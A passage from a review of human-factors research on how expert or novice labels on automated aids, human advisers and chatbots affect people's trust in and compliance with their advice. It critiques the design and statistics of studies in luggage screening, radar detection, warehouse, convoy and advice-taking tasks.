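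Professional screeners may also use an aid differently from students. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* recruited undergraduates from introductory psychology courses. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* suggests that novices base their decisions on an aid's recommendations, while experts use the aid to confirm their own decisions. An expert label may have less influence on someone who has already decided, although an expert screener who disagrees with the aid may also notice its mistakes sooner.

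Finally, weapons are much rarer at airports than in these experiments. If one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon, fewer than 1% of the alarms from a 90% reliable aid would be correct. Screeners would discover the false alarms when they searched the bags but would seldom learn what was in a bag they had let through, so nearly all the errors they knew about would be false alarms. Spain and Bliss noted in 2009 that the effect on trust of false alarms from expert-labelled aids had not been studied extensively.

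## Later tests in target detection and warehouse management

In his 2009 dissertation, Spain predicted that, as in luggage screening, trust and compliance would fall faster for an expert-labelled aid than for a novice-labelled one as people saw each make errors. Both measures fell during his experiment, but he reports that participants trusted and complied with the expert-labelled aid more throughout.

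### The radar task

Participants played military analysts searching simulated radar images for an enemy soldier, tank or Hum-V. Enemy objects faced left and friendly ones faced right. Each image stayed on the screen for one second before the aid's message appeared. Participants answered "present" or "absent", rated their trust in the diagnosis and learned whether their answer was correct. They did 96 trials with moderately distorted images and 96 with heavily distorted ones, in an order that varied between participants.

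Spain recruited 115 students and excluded nine who gave the same answer on every trial. Of the remaining 106, 40 used the expert-labelled aid, 40 used the novice-labelled aid and 26 worked without an aid.

On three quarters of the trials, the aid reported that a target could be present, with a confidence rating of 25%, 50% or 75%. The ratings were accurate, with targets present in 25%, 50% and 75% of the corresponding images. On the other trials, the aid displayed no message. It never reported that an image was free of targets.

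The instructions described CONTRAST DETECTOR as "a novice automated diagnostic aid" from a small college and said the Department of Defense was still considering whether to give it limited field tests. They described SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR as "an expert automated diagnostic aid" from a leading research firm and said the Department was already using it in the Middle East. Twenty people compared the two texts for grammar, length and clarity, and Spain rewrote the one part they found poorly matched. This made the texts similar in style, but the novice text still described the aid as performing poorly, as well as having a modest origin.

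### What the label changed

The two groups differed on nearly every measure of trust and behaviour that Spain took.

| Measure | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 | .001 |
| Trust in each diagnosis (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 | .003 |
| Trust at the end of each half (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 | .026 |
| Estimated reliability of the aid | 57% | 50% | .06 |
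| Compliance | .58 | .52 | .013 |
| False-alarm rate | .51 | .45 | .016 |

The label had a large effect on initial trust, a gap of more than one standard deviation. It affected behaviour much less, with a difference of about six answers in every hundred.

Those six answers are hard to interpret because the compliance score includes response bias. The aid always pointed towards a target, so Spain counted every "present" answer on an aided trial as compliance. The false-alarm rate was also six points higher with the expert label. Response bias (c) was −0.17 for the expert-labelled aid and −0.03 for the novice-labelled one, so the expert-label group leaned further towards "present". Overall detection scores did not differ by label. Half of the images contained a target, and misses and false alarms each lost one point, so finding six more targets per hundred while raising six more false alarms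 per hundred leaves the score unchanged.

The unaided trials could have shown whether the label changed people's use of the advice or their general readiness to report a target. Spain left these trials out of the compliance analysis but included them in the analysis of false alarms, where the label's effect did not vary significantly with the aid's rating or with whether the aid gave a message at all. The extra false alarms may therefore have been spread over the whole task, including the trials on which the expert-labelled aid gave no message. Measuring compliance against each person's unaided bias, as Wiczorek and colleagues did, would have separated changes in the use of advice from changes in general readiness to report a target.

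The word "compliance" also fits badly when the rating is low. A 25% rating means there is probably no target, so someone who answers "absent" has used the message correctly but counts as non-compliant. Participants answered "present" on 36% of trials with a 25% rating, 54% with a 50% rating and 75% with a 75% rating.

### Confidence ratings and expertise labels together

Spain added the ratings because earlier experiments suggested that they help people use an imperfect aid. He describes one by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots flew 28 simulated flights in icy conditions with a system that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Some pilots saw the system's confidence change during the flight, while for others its accuracy was fixed at 70%. Those who saw the changing confidence made better decisions and stalled less often, while the others tended to follow the system too readily.

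A rating should make a label less important, because the label describes the aid in general, whereas the rating applies to the image the person has just seen. In the radar task, the ratings were equally accurate for both groups, so someone who understood the ratings had no reason to care who built the aid.

But many participants misunderstood the ratings. They could read a 25% rating as a forecast that a target was unlikely, or as a sign that the aid was unreliable. Many wrote that they thought the aid was wrong when its rating was 25% or 50%, which suggests the second reading. Average trust in the diagnosis was 3.07 at the 75% rating, 2.57 at 50% and 2.49 at 25%, although a 25% rating is as informative as a 75% one. Spain suggests that the display might have worked better if it had reported 75% confidence that no target was present, but he warns that people also interpret negative statements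 poorly.

This misunderstanding probably cost participants points. With heavily distorted images, their sensitivity was close to zero at every rating, so the rating was almost the only useful information they had. The best policy was to answer "present" at 75% and "absent" at 25%, and to guess on the rest. With 24 trials of each kind, that gives on average

18 + 18 + 12 + 12 = 60 correct answers out of 96.

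The average score on these images was about 109. Participants started with 100 points and won or lost one point per trial, so they got about 52 right. They would have done about as well by matching, which means answering "present" on 75% of the trials with a 75% rating and 25% of those with a 25% rating. Matching would give 24 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 15 correct answers at each of those two ratings and 54 overall.

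Spain nevertheless treats matching as the optimal level of compliance. By that standard, participants complied too much when the expert-labelled aid gave a poor image a 75% rating, because they answered "present" 82% of the time. But if the image gave them no useful information, they would have scored even higher by answering "present" every time. Answering "present" more often helped at the 75% rating, made no difference at 50% and did harm at 25%. Whether the expert label led participants to overuse the aid therefore depends on the rating and cannot be determined from the average compliance rate.

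Spain also found that people with the aid were no more sensitive than people without it (0.29 against 0.31). He appears to have calculated sensitivity separately for each rating and then averaged the results. If so, the comparison could not have shown the main benefit of the ratings, which is to distinguish images rated 75% from images rated 25%. Among images rated 75%, the rating cannot help anyone tell which ones contain a target.

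Spain and Bliss used the same task and ratings with 41 students, and found that the label affected compliance only when the images were poor. Their expert-labelled aid was a highly advanced system with superior test scores. They described the other aid as obsolete, with outdated algorithms, so "novice" meant old rather than inexperienced.

With poor images, when the aid gave a 75% rating, participants answered "present" on 85% of trials if it was labelled an expert and 74% if it was labelled a novice. At the 50% rating, the figures were 66% and 53%. At the 25% rating, they were 37% and 42%, which was not a significant difference. With clear images, the label had no reliable effect at any rating.

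These figures are some evidence that an expert label does more than create a general bias towards "present". Such a bias should raise "present" answers at all three ratings. Instead, the share of "present" answers changed by 48 percentage points between the lowest and highest ratings for the expert-labelled aid and by only 32 for the novice-labelled one, as though people gave more weight to an expert's ratings in both directions. The dissertation doesn't clearly repeat this pattern, because its expert-label group also answered "present" more often at the 25% rating when the images were clear.

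The smaller experiment also has weaknesses. The difference at the 75% rating was only borderline significant (p = .05). The false-alarm rates that Spain and Bliss give for the 50% rating, .68 and .58, cannot both be right, since .58 is also their average for the two groups combined. Their test statistic is consistent with a rate nearer .50 for the novice-labelled aid. They do not say whether any of the 41 students also took part in the dissertation study, which came from the same university in the same year, so the second result may not be independent of the first. They also did not analyse change over time, so their experiment can only show how much a label raises compliance, not how errors affect compliance afterwards.

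### The missing reversal

On average, the expert-labelled aid kept its advantage, as Spain concluded, but its advantage in trust shrank from 1.18 points on the seven-point scale before the first trial to 0.47 in the ratings taken at the end of each half. Trust fell more for the expert-labelled aid (by about 1.5 points) than for the novice-labelled one (about 0.8), but remained higher. The comparison is rough, because the later questionnaire had somewhat different items and Spain did not test the change. Ordinary learning could also explain the larger drop, since half of the aid's messages accompanied an image with no target and both groups ended with reliability estimates not far from 50%.

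Spain predicted that compliance would fall faster for the expert-labelled aid. He tested this with the interaction of label, confidence rating and session, which was not significant (F = 0.36). But that interaction tests whether the ratings altered the decline differently for the two labels. The direct test of his prediction is the interaction of label and session. He gives no figure for it, though its absence from his list of significant results suggests that it was not significant either.

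It is also unclear what he meant by a session. He lists three in his design but describes only two in his procedure, one for each level of image quality. His analysis combines three sessions with both levels of image quality, so he probably divided each half of the experiment into thirds. In that case, the "first session" mixes the opening trials with trials from just after the break, when participants had already used the aid for 96 trials. If the label's effect had faded during the first half, this averaging would have hidden part of the change.

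Spain did not pursue one result that bears directly on the crossover. Label, image quality and session interacted to affect compliance (p = .020), meaning that the label's effect changed over time differently with clear images than with poor ones. He reports no averages for this interaction. Participants could see the aid's errors more easily in clear images, so the expert-labelled aid may have lost its advantage there, or even fallen behind, while keeping it with poor images. The opposite is also possible. Without those averages, the claim that the advantage lasted throughout applies only to the two kinds of image averaged together.

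The interaction may also be due to chance. It was one of 15 effects tested in an exploratory analysis, and with that many tests a p-value of .020 is not rare. The same test value and p-value, 3.99 and .020, also appear in the trust analysis for a different interaction, so one of the two results could be a copying error.

Spain suggests that the confidence ratings prevented the reversal. The earlier aids gave a verdict of "present" or "absent", while his gave a likelihood. An aid that reports a target in an empty image is wrong. But a quarter of the images that a well-calibrated aid rates at 75% should be empty, so a user who sees an empty image with that rating has less reason to feel that an expert has failed.

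The idea is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it because every aided participant saw the ratings. The relevant results are mostly unfavourable. Spain had predicted that high ratings would particularly protect the expert-labelled aid, but found no such effect on trust or compliance. With clear images and a 75% rating, average compliance across both labels held steady for two sessions (.74 and .75), then fell to .63. High ratings may have delayed the loss of compliance without favouring the expert-labelled aid.

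The participants' comments are a bigger problem for his explanation. If people thought the aid was wrong whenever it gave a 25% or 50% rating, two-thirds of its messages would have looked like failures, making the aid seem worse than it was. The effect should have been strongest for an aid with a reputation for excellence. A proper test would give half of the participants under each label the ratings and the other half a plain verdict.

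### Expectations in a simulated warehouse

Mayer's master's thesis, *The manipulation of user expectancies* (2008), seems to contradict both the crossover and the lasting advantage. As Spain summarises it, people who expected an automated warehouse system to perform well depended on it more than people with low expectations, but only during the first session.

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) describe what seems to be the same experiment in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a technical report for the farm-machinery maker Deere, although they do not identify it as the thesis experiment. It was the last of three studies. In the first, 53 students estimated how often automated systems perform as intended, and then read about a particular warehouse system. A flattering description raised the average estimate from 90% to 95%, and an unflattering one lowered it from 87% to 72%. The initial estimates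 were already so high that the flattering description could raise them only slightly, and most of the difference between the groups came from the unflattering one.

In the second study, which used a simulated tractor and a collision warning that was 90% reliable, the effect of a description lasted through 30 minutes of occasional errors. The evidence is weak because only 13 participants remained in the analysis after computer faults and the removal of two people who had checked for obstacles far more often than the others.

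The warehouse experiment was much larger, with 60 adults aged about 20 and 60 aged about 70. Participants matched incoming packages to a list while an aid monitored the loading of a truck and alerted them when it was full. They could hold down a key to look inside the truck, but doing so hid the packages. Sending off a full truck earned 100 points, and sending off a part-filled truck or overloading one lost 200. The 160 trucks came in four blocks of 40, and the aid was correct for 90% of them in the first three blocks and 60% in the last. Its errors were all false alarms for half of the participants and all misses for the other half.

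The flattering description presented the aid as a well-proven product from a company that had entered the field in 1975, and promised "no performance errors". The unflattering one presented it as an untested first prototype from a company that had entered the field in 2000, and predicted a low level of performance with some errors. Both texts directly predict the aid's accuracy as well as describing its origin, and neither uses the word "expert" or "novice". A third group read a standard description, which called the aid very reliable but said it might produce false alarms or misses.

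Among the younger adults, the descriptions affected dependence in the first block, where it averaged 58% with the flattering description, 41% with the unflattering one and 35% with the standard one. Mayer and colleagues found no significant effect on compliance or reliance in later blocks and concluded that the influence of expectations had disappeared.

The compliance figures for the younger adults show a different pattern. The report's printed averages for the first block do not fit its other results, so the first column is calculated from the group differences it also gives.

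| Description | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 70.0% | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| Unflattering | 54.3% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| Standard | 49.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

The gap between the flattering and unflattering descriptions was about 16 points in the first two blocks and 10.5 in the third. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the second block, although this gap had not shrunk. The test compared all three groups, and the main change was that the standard group, which had complied least at first, rose to a level between the other two.

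A significant result in one block and a non-significant result in the next do not show that the effect changed. Showing a change would require testing whether the difference between groups varied across blocks, but Mayer and colleagues analysed each block separately. The experiment was also small, with 20 younger readers per description, and compliance rates had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. By the approximation used earlier for the luggage-screening groups, the true difference would have to be about 27 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. An effect of 10 or 15 points could easily have persisted unnoticed.

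Between the first and third blocks, compliance fell by 12 points after the flattering description and by about 7 after the unflattering one. As with trust in the radar task, compliance fell slightly more for the aid with the better reputation but remained higher.

In the first block, older adults complied with about 82% of alerts after the flattering description and 81% after the unflattering one. In the third block, the order reversed, with 73% after the flattering description and 77% after the unflattering one. This four-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had 20 people and the standard deviations were more than 35 points.

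The type of error mattered far more than the description. Younger adults whose aid gave false alarms complied 47% of the time in the first block and 35% in the third. For those whose aid made only misses, so that every alert was correct, compliance rose from 68% to 72%. The effect of error type on compliance did not differ significantly between descriptions in any block, for either age group. A difference would be expected if false alarms did special harm to an aid with a strong reputation, but each combination of description and error type had only ten people per age group.

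The flattering description said the aid would make no errors, but the aid made four in the first 40 trucks. Younger adults who had read this description still complied more in that block than those who had read about an untested prototype. In the fourth block, errors became four times as common, but compliance among younger adults who had read the flattering description still did not fall significantly below that of the other groups.

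## Human and machine advisers with different expertise labels

In the luggage, radar and warehouse experiments, each participant had one adviser and could weigh its advice only against their own judgement. People at work often have two advisers, who may disagree. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) gives the example of two aircraft on a collision course in 2002. The automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller told the second pilot to descend. He obeyed the controller, and the planes collided. His decision depended on how he compared the two advisers, which an experiment with one adviser cannot measure.

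### The convoy task

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, put 40 people in a similar position with a computer task called Convoy Leader, in which they chose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. The automated adviser was a map showing three routes, the sites of past roadside bombs, and areas of insurgent activity. Its recommendation was implicit, in that one route passed the fewest bomb sites and the least insurgent activity, whereas a human adviser recommended a route outright.

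Lyons and Stokes varied the danger across three scenarios. Participants followed the human less when the danger was highest, although they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source. Pearson and colleagues questioned this result because the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent across scenarios and the sample was small. In their study, 126 students made a single choice among three routes. An intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended one route, the map recommended another, and neither recommended the third. Students who thought the situation riskier reported more trust in the officer, and those who found the task more demanding reported less trust in the map.

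These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and observed what people chose. Pearson and colleagues correlated questionnaire answers that the students gave after choosing. A student who already trusted the officer might therefore have taken his warnings more seriously and rated the risk higher.

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, a second report on the same students by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, adds data on which source the students followed. Slightly more of them followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant. The trust ratings cannot show which source they trusted more, because the questionnaires about the officer and the map had different questions. The two reports also list the same averages for different measures. For example, 67.4 is the workload score in one and trust in the human in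 the other.

Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was "not true automation", because it left the user to do the work. Users who preferred the officer in this task may therefore have done so because the officer told them the answer.

### Adding pedigree to the convoy task

None of these studies told participants how expert either adviser was. Carl Pearson, Michael Geden and Christopher Mayhorn added that information in *Who's the real expert here?* (2019). Their participants chose convoy routes with advice from a human and an automated adviser, and read controlled descriptions of both, as in Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage-screening study. These descriptions, too, may have included claims about performance.

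According to a conference account by two of the three researchers, 200 participants made eight decisions each, and either adviser could have high or low pedigree. The advisers gave conflicting information in only two of the eight decisions. Only those two could show which adviser a participant preferred, because in the other six, following one adviser meant following the other.

The journal article and the conference account describe the same task and comparison and report the same finding in almost the same words, so they are very probably about one experiment. The group had reused a sample before. The 126 students appear in both 2016 reports and, it seems, in *Leading the Convoy*, which compares them with 29 special operations personnel. Unless the journal article used new participants, the convoy evidence on pedigree should count as one experiment.

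Participants trusted the human adviser more, and this preference reversed only when the machine had far greater pedigree. Trust strongly predicted which adviser they followed. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn add that trust in the human was generally higher even when people saw the machine as similar to an expert.

"Far greater" sounds like a measured threshold, but the design could not have produced one. Two levels of pedigree for each adviser make four pairings, and the machine outranks the human in only one of them, when an expert machine appears beside a novice human. The reversal must have occurred there. Suppose that a person favours the machine when

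m − h > b

where m and h are the expertise that the descriptions give the machine and the human, and b is the head start that the human enjoys. If g is the gap between the high and low descriptions, m − h is zero in the two equal pairings, −g when only the human is an expert, and g when only the machine is. The human won at zero and the machine won at g, so b lies somewhere between the two. Locating it would take descriptions of intermediate expertise. The value of g also depends on how those particular texts were worded, and a kinder description of the novice would shrink it.

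The choices are also a coarse measure, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference in one of the pairings. If each participant saw one pairing, about 50 people saw each pairing and made two choices apiece between conflicting advisers, or about 100 in total. The margin of error for a proportion near one half is then about 10 percentage points if a person's two choices are unrelated, and about 14 if they always match.

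This preference is the opposite of the one in luggage screening, where *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability* reports that people depended more on a novice machine than on a novice human. The tasks may explain the difference. People expect a computer to be good at finding a knife in an X-ray image, while an officer might know things about a hostile city that aren't in any database.

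### The same advice under different descriptions

Experiments have found both "algorithm aversion", which means giving less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, and "algorithm appreciation", which means giving it more. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, proposed that the results differ because the studies described the advisers differently. The human was often a physician, a financial expert or a "very well qualified person" in studies that found aversion, and usually another participant in studies that found appreciation. The 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues fits this pattern, since it compared "a human" with "an expert system" and found a preference for the machine.

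To test the idea, Hou and Jung recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for pay. Every question had an answer between 0 and 100. Analytical questions asked, for example, how many shapes in a picture were green triangles, and creative ones asked how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another. The participant answered, saw an adviser's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number from 6 to 9, whoever had supposedly made it. Hou and Jung measured

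influence = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

A person who first answers 40, sees a suggestion of 48 and settles on 44 has an influence score of 0.5.

In the first two experiments, every participant received suggestions from both kinds of adviser. Only the names, pictures and descriptions changed between the experiments.

| | Human adviser | Machine adviser | Influence of human | Influence of machine |
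|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Another Mechanical Turk worker, who had outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | An AI, which had outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2 | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | An algorithm made by combining several workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Participants thus showed appreciation in Experiment 1 (p < .001) and aversion in Experiment 2 (p = .005). Both differences are about half a standard deviation of the within-participant differences, a medium effect by psychologists' conventions, but they are small in the units of the task. Suggestions were on average 7.5 points from the first answer, so an extra 0.12 of influence moved the final answer by about one point on a 100-point scale.

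In Experiment 2, the experts' advantage over the algorithm came from the analytical questions. The two did not differ significantly on the creative questions. This is odd if participants read the same description before both kinds of question, because it said the experts' experience was in art and creativity. It would suggest that participants took "expert" as a general sign of status rather than as information about who knew the subject. However, the evidence that the two kinds of question differed is weak. The p-value was .007 in the ordinary analysis and .058 in the analysis that Hou and Jung considered more suitable for their data.

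### Perceived expertise

After each set of questions, participants rated the adviser's "expert power", meaning influence that comes from having more knowledge or competence than others. These ratings accounted for most of the labels' effect. In Experiment 1, the worker scored 3.0 points lower than the AI, and each additional point was associated with 0.037 more influence. The ratings therefore accounted for 3.0 × 0.037 = 0.11 of the total difference in influence of 0.12. In Experiment 2, the same calculation gives 0.10 out of 0.13.

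Hou and Jung conclude that expert power explains the effect. This is open to doubt because participants rated each adviser after deciding how far to follow it. Someone who has just moved three answers towards an adviser's suggestions has a reason to call that adviser competent. Still, the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* also reports that people use advice more when they think the adviser is expert, whether human or machine. It adds that people may judge the company behind an AI system as well as the system itself. In a study of retirement investment, people's view of the firm that supplied the advice affected how much they used the advice. A label identifying only who built an aid could have a similar effect.

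The number of participants Hou and Jung excluded is a bigger concern. They kept 47 of 120 in the first experiment and 36 of 120 in the second. They registered the exclusion rules in advance, after learning from a pilot study that many workers moved the sliders at random. But one rule removed anyone with an influence score below −0.5 or above 1.5, and this score is the outcome they were measuring. A participant who answers 50, sees a suggestion of 57 and changes the answer to 45 scores −0.71 and is excluded. Random clicking can produce such a score, but so can strong distrust of the adviser. The results therefore describe people who kept their answer or moved roughly towards the advice.

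### Six descriptions side by side

In their first two experiments, Hou and Jung changed the descriptions of the human and the machine together, so the results cannot show which change mattered more. In the third, they used three descriptions of the human and three of the machine, and asked only analytical questions. They recruited 408 people, kept 129, and gave each of them one human adviser and one machine adviser.

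| Adviser | Description | Influence | Expert power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A group with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI | Outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm | Made by combining several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
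| Worker | Outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | 0.41 | 14.0 |

Humans and machines had about the same average influence across the descriptions (0.52 and 0.56). Hou and Jung then compared each human with each machine, as if every pair were a separate study. Of the nine pairs, two showed algorithm appreciation, one showed algorithm aversion, two were borderline and four were inconclusive. A researcher who compared only the AI with the worker would have reported that people prefer algorithms, while comparing only the algorithm with the experts would have led to the opposite conclusion.

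Those results illustrate well how studies in the same field can reach conflicting conclusions, but they are weak evidence about any particular pair of advisers. After Hou and Jung corrected for the number of comparisons among all six advisers, only two differences remained, both between humans. The experts had more influence than either the worker or the random person. Their test also treated the 258 scores as independent, although they came in pairs from 129 people.

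The influence of the three machine advisers ranged only from 0.51 to 0.61, with no significant difference among them, while that of the human advisers ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. People may respond more to a human's credentials than to a machine's. But Hou and Jung called none of their machines an expert or a novice, so the machine descriptions may have been less extreme than the human ones. Spain's two descriptions of a target detector differed much more, and they did change people's behavior.

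Participants read that the Mechanical Turk worker had outscored most others, yet they followed the worker no more than a person picked at random. The AI had the same record but was more influential. Describing two advisers identically therefore does not make them equal, because the words "AI" and "Mechanical Turk worker" already suggest different levels of competence. The convoy experiment also shows this, but there people preferred the human to a machine of equal pedigree, perhaps because military intelligence is a profession, unlike answering online surveys.

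### How much of the disagreement expertise explains

Hou and Jung showed that descriptions can turn appreciation into aversion. The earlier studies also differed in their tasks, measures and stakes, so this doesn't establish that descriptions had that effect there. Bigman and Gray, whom Hou and Jung cite, mostly found that people disliked machines making moral decisions, but the preference reversed when a medical computer system had a 95% success rate and the doctor had 75%. This supports the idea that competence matters, although a success rate describes accuracy rather than pedigree. In another of their experiments, however, people preferred "a human driver" to "an autonomous computer program". Neither description claims special expertise, so something else must explain the preference for the human.

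Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, object that expertise may be an incomplete explanation because "preferring" an adviser can mean either being persuaded by the advice or approving of its source. People may be persuaded by advice while disapproving of its source, in which case they would show aversion on one measure but not the other.

They tested this with two difficult legal decisions, whether to grant parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. In their first study, 196 people rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. The arguments shifted support by 5 to 9 points, and by about the same amount for both advisers. In the parole case, the data favoured the hypothesis of no difference between advisers by about four to one. In the insanity case, they favoured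 it by only two to one, which is inconclusive. Yet people approved of the AI less, by 8 points in the parole case (p = .06) and 10 in the insanity case (p = .02). People's approval of an adviser was not significantly related to how far its argument had shifted their support.

In the second study, each of 211 participants read one case in which the human and the AI argued opposite sides. The two were again about equally persuasive, and the data now favoured no difference by about six to one in both cases. The gap in approval was 11.5 points in the parole case and 23 in the insanity case. Participants also rated the AI slightly lower for performance trust, which covers competence and reliability, and much lower for moral trust, which covers honesty and good intentions.

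The size of the moral gap suggests that people objected to a machine giving moral advice at all. Participants rated how far they approved of the adviser "giving this particular advice". Someone who thought the AI's argument was sound could still disapprove because they believed no machine should have a say in a prisoner's parole, and an expert label would do little to change that view.

These results are compatible with Hou and Jung's because the two studies used different kinds of advice. Aydin and Malle's advisers gave reasons, which participants could judge on their merits, whereas Hou and Jung's gave only a number, so participants could judge only the source. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, which Dijkstra used to explain his law cases, participants could process the legal arguments through the central route but had to rely mostly on the peripheral route for the number guesses.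 A label should matter most when an aid gives a verdict without an explanation, as the aids in the luggage and radar tasks did.

In Hou and Jung's Experiment 1, the AI had more influence than the worker but no significant advantage in ratings of "referent power", which comes from admiration for someone's personal qualities. An adviser may therefore also be more influential without being better liked.

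It is less clear whether people usually distinguish between human and machine advisers more when acting on advice or when evaluating it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice when people had to decide whether to act on it, and little preference when they only evaluated it. Aydin and Malle found nearly the reverse, with equal influence but unequal approval. However, their participants only adjusted a rating about a stranger's case, which may be closer to evaluating advice than to following it.

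### Choosing between advisers and reacting to errors

Making people choose between advisers exaggerates differences in trust. Suppose there are only two routes, and a person thinks the officer is right 80% of the time and the machine 78%. If their errors are independent, the officer will be right in about 53 of every 100 disagreements. A person with nothing else to go on does best by siding with the officer every time, despite trusting the machine almost as much. With one adviser at a time, the same person would probably follow each about equally often. People in the convoy task could therefore prefer the human and still think highly of the machine.

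Single-aid experiments can show that an expert label raises compliance when the participant's only alternative is their own judgement of a blurred image, but not whether the label would still have that effect if a colleague disagreed with the aid. In the convoy task, participants did not favour a high-pedigree machine over a human with equally high pedigree. A hospital or an airline that gives its staff an "expert" aid is usually adding it to human advisers who have their own credentials, so comparing human and machine advisers may be closer to practice than testing a single aid.

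Neither the convoy experiment nor Hou and Jung's tests how people react to errors. Hou and Jung describe no feedback about accuracy, and every suggestion lay within nine points of what the participant already believed, so no adviser looked badly wrong. When advisers in the convoy task disagree, at least one has missed the safest route, but the disagreement does not show which. Participants may assume that the adviser with the lower pedigree made the mistake. If so, an expert label would protect an aid from blame unless feedback showed which adviser was wrong.

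A proper test would give people an expert-labelled and a novice-labelled adviser with the same accuracy, let them disagree often, reveal the right answer each time, and count how often people switch after each adviser's mistakes. The closest study is an X-ray screening experiment by Merritt, Sinha and Curran (2015), *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Participants received simultaneous and sometimes conflicting advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many made little use of either. Among those who did, people who liked the machine more than the human shifted towards it during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to which adviser they followed.

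This fits poorly with the convoy result, where trust strongly predicted choice. The difference may arise because eight decisions are too few for experience to outweigh a first impression, while a longer screening task gives people time to judge each adviser's record. But Merritt and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, so their experiment doesn't show whether an assigned expert label would lose its influence in the same way.

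## Chatbots and language models presented as professionals

The luggage and radar aids gave their verdicts as a word or a number, whereas a chatbot, a program that converses in text, replies in sentences. Its makers often describe it as an assistant, a tutor or a nurse. Most recent chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write more. An expert persona is an instruction or description that casts such a model as a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer. A persona that users read is a pedigree label, but one given to the model as an instruction may also change its answers. To measure the label's effect on users, an experiment therefore has to change the description and keep the answers the same.

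### A booking bot modelled on a toddler or a professional

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which five hired customer-support workers, rather than a language model, posed as a travel-booking bot in a text chat. Participants had to compare trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris, then choose two flights and a hotel. The workers searched a fixed database, kept a neutral tone and used template replies for common questions. If a question went beyond the database, they replied that they did not have the information. They never knew which description of the bot a participant had read, and they were randomly assigned to a new condition for each participant, so the bot behaved the same on average across conditions.

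A one-sentence description told participants that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. Two versions suggested high competence ("trained professional travel assistant" and "shrewd travel executive") and two suggested low competence ("toddler" and "inexperienced teenager"). A control group read no description. These labels are purer than most in the target-detection and warehouse studies because they contain no claims about algorithms or test results.

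The study's 140 participants rated the bot's usability before and after the chat. Afterwards, they also rated their willingness to keep using it and to cooperate with it. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Description | Usability, before | Usability, after | Willingness to keep using | Willingness to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High competence | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.69 |
| Low competence | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 | 4.39 |

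People expected a system described as a professional or an executive to be more usable, but ended up rating one described as a toddler or a teenager higher. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. They conclude that users are less forgiving when a system described as highly competent makes mistakes.

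The ratings do not support that last step. Usability rose by about half a point for the high-competence bot, so on average its users found it better than they had expected. The order reversed because the low-competence bot rose by 1.6 points. The experiment also included no planned mistakes. The nearest thing to a failure was an apology for missing information, and Khadpe and colleagues did not measure how people reacted to these. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much errors hurt users' opinions of a bot.

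Participants may also have judged the bot by a different standard depending on how it was described. Booking two flights would be impressive for a toddler but ordinary for a travel professional, so the same performance might earn a 4 under the first description and a 3 under the second. This would explain the usability ratings better than it would explain willingness to use the bot again.

A follow-up study compared the "trained professional" on its own with four descriptions that implied less competence, with 20 people reading each. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 3.35 for the professional, 3.45 for a "recent graduate", 3.55 for a "young student" and 4.42 for the toddler. Only the toddler stood out statistically. Willingness to cooperate was higher for the professional (3.87) than for a "middle schooler" (3.52). Most of the drop in adoption at higher competence comes from the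 toddler, an extreme description that no company would choose, although Khadpe and colleagues describe the drop as steady. A recent graduate is a more realistic novice, and it scored only 0.1 points above the professional, in groups with standard deviations above 1.4.

In a third study, 80 other people read a description of the bot but never used it. Their willingness to try it averaged 3.35 when it was described as a professional and 1.63 when it was described as a toddler. In the follow-up study, the professional's score after use was the same, while the toddler's was nearly three points higher. The match may be a coincidence because the questions and the people differed, but the comparison again suggests that experience raised opinions of the toddler and had little effect on opinions of the professional.

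None of these studies measured whether people followed advice, because the bot only listed options. The kinds of words people used in the chats did not differ significantly between the descriptions of the bot.

### The same text from a general and a specialist model

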